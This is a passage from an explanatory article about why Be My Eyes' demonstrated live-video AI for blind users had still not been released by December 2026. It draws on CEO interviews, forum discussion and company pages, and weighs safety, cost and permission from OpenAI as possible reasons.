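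The figure therefore rests on one person's recollection from nearly a year later. It is still plausible, because eight to twelve weeks from 28 May would be 23 July to 20 August, and on 8 July Bashin told the convention in Orlando that the feature was weeks away. Whether or not Buckley gave the number, his company was encouraging people to expect live video that summer.

### Buckley's regret

In November 2024 Jonathan Mosen, who hosts the National Federation of the Blind's technology podcast, asked Buckley what the holdup was. Buckley thought OpenAI was working on "testing, safety, a whole bunch of things". He was unhappy that the product wasn't out, but said the delay wasn't the fault of OpenAI, which he called a great partner. If he had known that people would still be waiting six months later, he said, "I wouldn't have released that video." It had created an expectation that Be My Eyes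 hadn't met, and he hated overpromising.

He regretted the timing but didn't suggest that the film exaggerated what the AI could do. He told Mosen he still had a version on his own phone and found it "stunning". Having a working copy probably made the release seem closer than it was. He also said Be My Eyes hadn't beta tested the feature, so the test Lane had mentioned in May still hadn't happened.

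Buckley's kind words about OpenAI should be read with some caution. Be My Eyes had 20 staff at the time and depended on OpenAI for its AI feature, so he had good reason to be polite. But he volunteered that his decision to release the film had been a mistake, when he could have just blamed OpenAI for the wait, and that makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

Mosen then asked what a blind person should do if the connection became patchy or the AI hallucinated. Buckley replied that these might be among the reasons OpenAI was being "really deliberate", but said OpenAI hadn't told him so. He also worried that blind people might rely on the AI too much, and that some would use it recklessly, as some people drive at 100 miles an hour. He thought it might struggle in noisy places too, because the user has to talk to it all the time.

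Noise is an obvious problem for a user hailing a taxi beside traffic, and lost connections are a problem anywhere. Mosen's internet failed as the interview was ending, and he had to pass on Buckley's last points himself.

Over-reliance is harder to fix because it can get worse as the product improves. Users who haven't noticed a mistake for six months may stop checking. Buckley said he hadn't been able to get GPT to make anything up in the previous five or six months. Mosen was less impressed, saying that it still got facts wrong and sometimes misdescribed things. It makes little difference to someone trying to hail a taxi whether the AI invented one or mistook a passing van for one.

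Even so, Buckley put himself "90% more on the optimism and excitement side". When Mosen asked which jobs would still suit a human volunteer better, Buckley said he didn't know yet, because the feature hadn't been through testing. He mentioned medical information as a case where people might trust a person more. He also said he had been surprised that calls to volunteers went up while use of the AI was growing.

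### Another spring without it

OpenAI released live video in ChatGPT the following month. That made the wait in Be My Eyes harder to understand, since the public could now use something at least similar to what the film showed. Buckley discussed it again in March 2025 at CSUN, an assistive technology conference. In the notes for *Be My Eyes CEO Talks Mac OS App & ‘That’ Video* (2025), Double Tap promises a candid answer about why the feature wasn't available and "what the team is doing to bring it to life". Be My Eyes was apparently still trying to release it at that point.

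On 25 April, nearly a year after the film, Unregistered User (2025) asked on AppleVis whether the back end was proving too expensive, in a post titled *When is be my eyes going to get the live feature*. Chris, the first to reply, guessed that the developers weren't confident enough in the AI's accuracy. Chris was content to wait ("It'll be ready when it's ready"), preferring a polished product to one that often gave misleading information about something so important. Callum Stoneman also expected the feature to come eventually and suspected that the Be My Eyes team were as frustrated as their users.

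Others had mostly given up. IPhoneski doubted that the feature would ever arrive and thought the existing photo descriptions had too many errors to be good for anything but funny pictures from the internet. Holger Fiallo wondered if, like Apple's delayed new version of Siri, it didn't exist. That suspicion goes too far, because Bashin had used live video in front of a convention audience. Still, a long delay can make people doubt a film they had no particular reason to doubt when it came out.

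The two camps disagreed more about trust than about quality. Chris and IPhoneski both wanted accurate descriptions, but Chris took the delay as a sign that someone was working on them. Instead of waiting, Saqib had switched to a Google phone with live video and now used it more than an iPhone.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Testing and safety is the only explanation Buckley gave in a recorded interview, and he introduced it with "I think". It was a reasonable answer in November 2024, but it became less complete a month later, when OpenAI judged live video safe enough for ChatGPT subscribers, with a warning. OpenAI could still have wanted a higher standard for Be My Eyes, where nearly everyone using the AI would be unable to check it by looking. The failures the Michigan researchers found, such as promising an alert and then staying silent, would have been a good reason to hold live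 video back from the app.

The claim that OpenAI hadn't given permission comes from users. Stoneman wrote in Unregistered User's thread that Be My Eyes couldn't release the feature because OpenAI hadn't yet approved it. TheBlindGuy07, recalling a Double Tap interview, reported that OpenAI had asked for the film but now wouldn't give Be My Eyes access. Stoneman didn't attribute the claim about permission to Buckley, and TheBlindGuy07 was vague about the reasons, so neither post is as good evidence as a statement from Buckley himself.

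Still, OpenAI's permission, or at least technical access to its model, must have mattered. Be My AI sends users' photos to OpenAI for processing, and a live version built on an OpenAI model would have had to send the company video. But this does not fully explain the wait, because OpenAI might have withheld access over safety, cost or something else.

The most common guess on AppleVis was that computing demands were causing the delay. Devin Prater thought live video took too much GPU power, and Gokul had heard the same but didn't say from whom. Buckley had named GPUs as a constraint on live video in general, but that was before the film and the delay.

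A rough calculation suggests why the guess is attractive. Buckley told Mosen that Be My Eyes handled well over 100,000 AI sessions a day. With one photo each, 100,000 sessions would involve 100,000 images. If each were instead a five-minute live session at 2 frames a second, the lower end of Lane's estimate for the London prototype, the total would be 60 million images a day. The increase might be far smaller, because real photo sessions often include several pictures and engineers can shrink or skip video frames, but it would still be large. Be My Eyes doesn't charge blind users, and even ChatGPT's paying subscribers had a daily limit.

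A member called Peter suggested a compromise. He said a service that took a picture every second or two would be great and need much less computing power. At one picture every two seconds, the five-minute session would use 150 images instead of 600. A taxi in view for 7.2 seconds would still appear in three or four of them. That might be enough for the AI to spot it, if it checked each picture without waiting for a question.

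Be My Eyes also had other work. Buckley told Mosen that most of his engineers had spent six months connecting the app to Meta's smart glasses. A company of 20 people can't do many large projects at once, though Buckley didn't give the glasses work as a reason for the delay.

Be My Eyes' forecasts could be optimistic even for products that didn't depend on OpenAI's video plans. Its Mac app describes what is on a computer screen and doesn't need live video from a phone. In the April 2025 thread, mr grieves reported hearing Buckley say that the app was a couple of months away, all being well. Be My Eyes released it on 6 July 2026, more than a year later (Be My Eyes, 2026).

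The immediate obstacle, at least up to April 2025, seems to have been a lack of permission from OpenAI, and the likeliest reasons for that are safety and cost. Cost probably mattered more once OpenAI had released the feature to paying users. However, OpenAI's reasons aren't public, and Buckley's best-documented answer was only his impression of what OpenAI was doing.

### The position in December 2026

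Nearly 31 months after the film, Be My Eyes' website, help pages, app listing and newsletter contain no announcement of a release or public test of live video AI, and no statement that the company has dropped the idea. The company may be testing it privately, but ordinary users still get an AI that works on pictures.

The clearest statement is in *Using Be My AI*, an undated Be My Eyes help page. Its answer to whether users can send Be My AI a video is "No", followed by "But hopefully someday…" The Be My Eyes listing in Apple's App Store likewise describes sending images and asking questions about them, and doesn't mention live video. That omission is weak evidence by itself because some of the listing is out of date. It gives a figure of more than 7 million volunteers, while the company now counts 10 million.

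The company's recent posts also suggest that live video AI hasn't arrived. In its April newsletter, Be My Eyes (2026) described Be My AI as a tool for understanding the world "through photos" and recommended good lighting and centred objects. Be My Eyes' *The next evolution of accessibility*, the product page for Be My AI, advertises image descriptions. A post of 1 December by Be My Eyes (2026) about help with the streaming service Pluto TV ends with a list of the company's products that doesn't include live video AI.

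That post's phrase "live video call" is easy to misread, but it means a call to a trained customer support worker at Pluto TV. In August Be My Eyes (2026) announced "live video" and "real-time visual assistance" for customers of the phone company Tracfone, also from human staff. Video from Meta's glasses goes to humans too, whether volunteers, friends and family, or company staff. Buckley told Mosen in 2024 that he was talking with Meta about putting Be My AI on the glasses, but the help page still rules out using it with wearable devices.

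It is also unclear which model Be My AI uses. Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance* credits "the GPT language model from OpenAI" without a version number. The American Foundation for the Blind reported a move to GPT-4o in May 2024, but OpenAI has released several generations of models since, and Be My Eyes may have switched more than once.

Be My Eyes and OpenAI are still on good terms, and OpenAI and Microsoft are the first backers of a new Be My Eyes Foundation, which is meant to keep AI tools free for blind people. In Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*, Buckley warned of a "digital divide" in which people with less money get worse AI. Live video has so far roughly fit that pattern, since OpenAI offered it first to subscribers while users of the free app waited. Google has since narrowed the gap for people with a suitable Android phone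 through the Guided Vision mode that Keverenge described.

### The photo feature that users do have

Meanwhile, a University of Maryland study found that Be My AI's answers are often long but leave out the particular visual detail a blind person was after. Mirchandani (2026) reported the finding in October in *AI can describe a picture*.

To suit screen readers, Be My AI delivers each answer only once it is complete, so a longer answer takes longer both to arrive and to hear. This delay is a nuisance when the user is identifying a tin of soup, but it could make a live version useless for moving things, because a taxi would be gone before the AI had finished describing the street.

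Short answers can be a problem too. Mosen told Buckley that users of Meta's glasses complained the AI was so terse that they had to "play 20 questions with it". Buckley thought most people liked Be My AI because its descriptions were so full. Someone exploring an art gallery may want full detail, while someone looking for a taxi wants only a few words at the right moment. The AI has to determine which kind of answer the user needs, and with live video it would have to do so again every time the scene changed.

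For now, a Be My Eyes user who wants a taxi can call a volunteer, point the phone at the road and ask them to say when one is coming.
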